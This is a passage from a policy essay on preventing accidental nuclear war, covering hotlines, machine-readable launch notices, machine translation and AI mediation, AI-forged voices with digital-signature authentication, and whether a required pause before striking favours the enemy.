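Most recorded hotline failures were refusals to respond, and CATALINK can't make anyone answer. It would, however, remove the excuse that the line was down. When a line may have been cut, silence could mean a broken cable or the start of an attack. If both sides know the link is working, the caller can tell that the other side is choosing not to answer. That would be useful in a crisis that begins with cyberattacks, but it would not always calm the caller.

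#### Notices that machines can read

Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before testing long-range missiles, including the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. They send these notices in a fixed format through permanent centres. China also gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

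Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Historians disagree about how dangerous the moment was. A machine-readable notice could have gone straight into the radar's software, which would have labelled the track "scientific rocket, expected".

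Armed forces could extend the idea to drones by having them broadcast their location, their owner and whether they are heading home. Each navy would have to reveal positions it would rather hide, so this is realistic only near borders and in peacetime.

An attacker could also send false notices. If Blue's software lowers its threat estimate whenever Red announces an exercise, Red will announce one before it attacks. The software should therefore lower its estimate only when radar confirms that the activity matches the notice, such as one rocket on the announced path. Thirty rockets after a notice of one should raise the estimate more than thirty rockets with no notice.

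Such messages would also replace some human contact. Officers who get every position automatically have less reason to call about a stray aircraft, and may know each other less well when something happens that the message format doesn't cover.

#### Translation and mediation

When Kosygin's threat came over the hotline on 10 June 1967, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington. He checked the Russian text and confirmed that the word "military" was there. Software could now translate such a message in seconds. Both sides could also translate it independently and have a program mark the phrases where the two versions differ. A person like Thompson should then check those phrases.

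Machine translation between commands would cost little, and people already rely on it for less dangerous conversations. The risk is a fluent mistranslation that nobody questions, so a force that dismissed its human translators to save money would lose its best check against such errors.

AI mediation is much further from use. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, in which a language model wrote statements summing up a group's views on divisive questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But unlike generals in a crisis, they had no reason to deceive the mediator. It is also hard to imagine Beijing accepting a mediator built by Google, or Washington accepting a Chinese one.

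### Forged voices

A fake phone call caused a military alert between two nuclear-armed states long before AI could imitate voices. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called Pakistan's president and threatened war. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Mukherjee denied making the call. Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, wrote in her memoirs that when she reached Mukherjee, he asked whether he would be away from Delhi, in his constituency, if India were about to start a war.

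The impostor needed only a phone, and AI makes this kind of impersonation easier and more convincing. In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to at least three foreign ministers.

Forgery hurts personal ties most, because it lets an enemy use a familiar voice to deceive. In the invented phone call at the start, a trusted friend's reassurance brought the chance of an attack down from 50% to 10%, and the officer held fire. If he believed that the enemy would fake his friend's voice in half of real attacks, he would expect to hear the reassuring words in 99 of the 180 real attacks and 171 of the 180 false alarms. The chance of an attack after the call would then be about 37%, above his threshold of 30%, so he would strike.

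Authentication can restore most of what he lost. If he thought a forger would get through in only 5% of real attacks, he would put the chance of a real attack at about 13% after the call and hold fire again.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow had a safeguard against forged messages. The two governments enciphered their messages with tapes of random characters, and each delivered its tapes to the other's capital through its embassy. Someone without the tape could not send a readable message, but might have altered one by guessing its wording, which modern methods prevent.

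To use digital signatures, each government keeps a secret key and gives the other a matching public key, ideally by hand. The sender's terminal combines the message with the secret key to produce a long number, the signature. The receiver's terminal uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that message, and the check fails if anyone has changed a word. The message should also carry the time and a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine "no attack is coming" in March and replay it in May. Terminals can sign speech in the same way.

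The officer should also verify the caller's identity by calling back on a line he already trusts. If the two are old acquaintances, each can ask about something that only they know and neither has ever written down.

Authentication is the most mature of these remedies because armed forces already know how to build it. A digital signature proves which terminal sent a message, but the person using the terminal may be lying, misinformed or coerced. Authentication also works only on lines that both sides set up beforehand, so a minister who answers a private phone is as exposed to impostors as Pakistan's president was.

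### Does a pause hand the enemy time?

Many officers would object to the required pause, with good reason, because a mobile missile launcher can drive away in minutes. If Red knows that Blue always waits ten minutes and then calls, Red can plan an attack that takes nine minutes. Red also learns from the call which of its moves Blue has noticed.

Part of the reply is that the rule would stop Blue only from attacking first. During the ten minutes, Blue's forces could still shoot back, take cover, move aircraft and warn their ships.

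How much harm the pause does also depends on how often the alarms are real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a call clears up 60% of false alarms and makes the response to every real attack late.

| | False alarms | Real attacks | Mistaken strikes avoided | Late responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 alarms in a tense peace | 90 | 10 | 54 | 10 |
| 100 alarms during a war | 10 | 90 | 6 | 90 |

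The officers are right about wartime, and the rule should lapse once serious fighting begins. In a tense peace, the pause prevents more than five mistaken attacks for each response it delays. Whether that justifies the pause depends on how much would be lost by responding late, which is probably very little in an encounter between two patrol ships.

Bombers parked on a known runway, or satellites that can't dodge, might not survive if the response is delayed. This is the weakest point in the case for pauses, because a mistaken strike would also be most disastrous here. A commander who expects to lose his bombers while he makes a call is unlikely to keep the rule, whatever his government has signed. His government could do more for both sides by dispersing the bombers, which would give him time to call.
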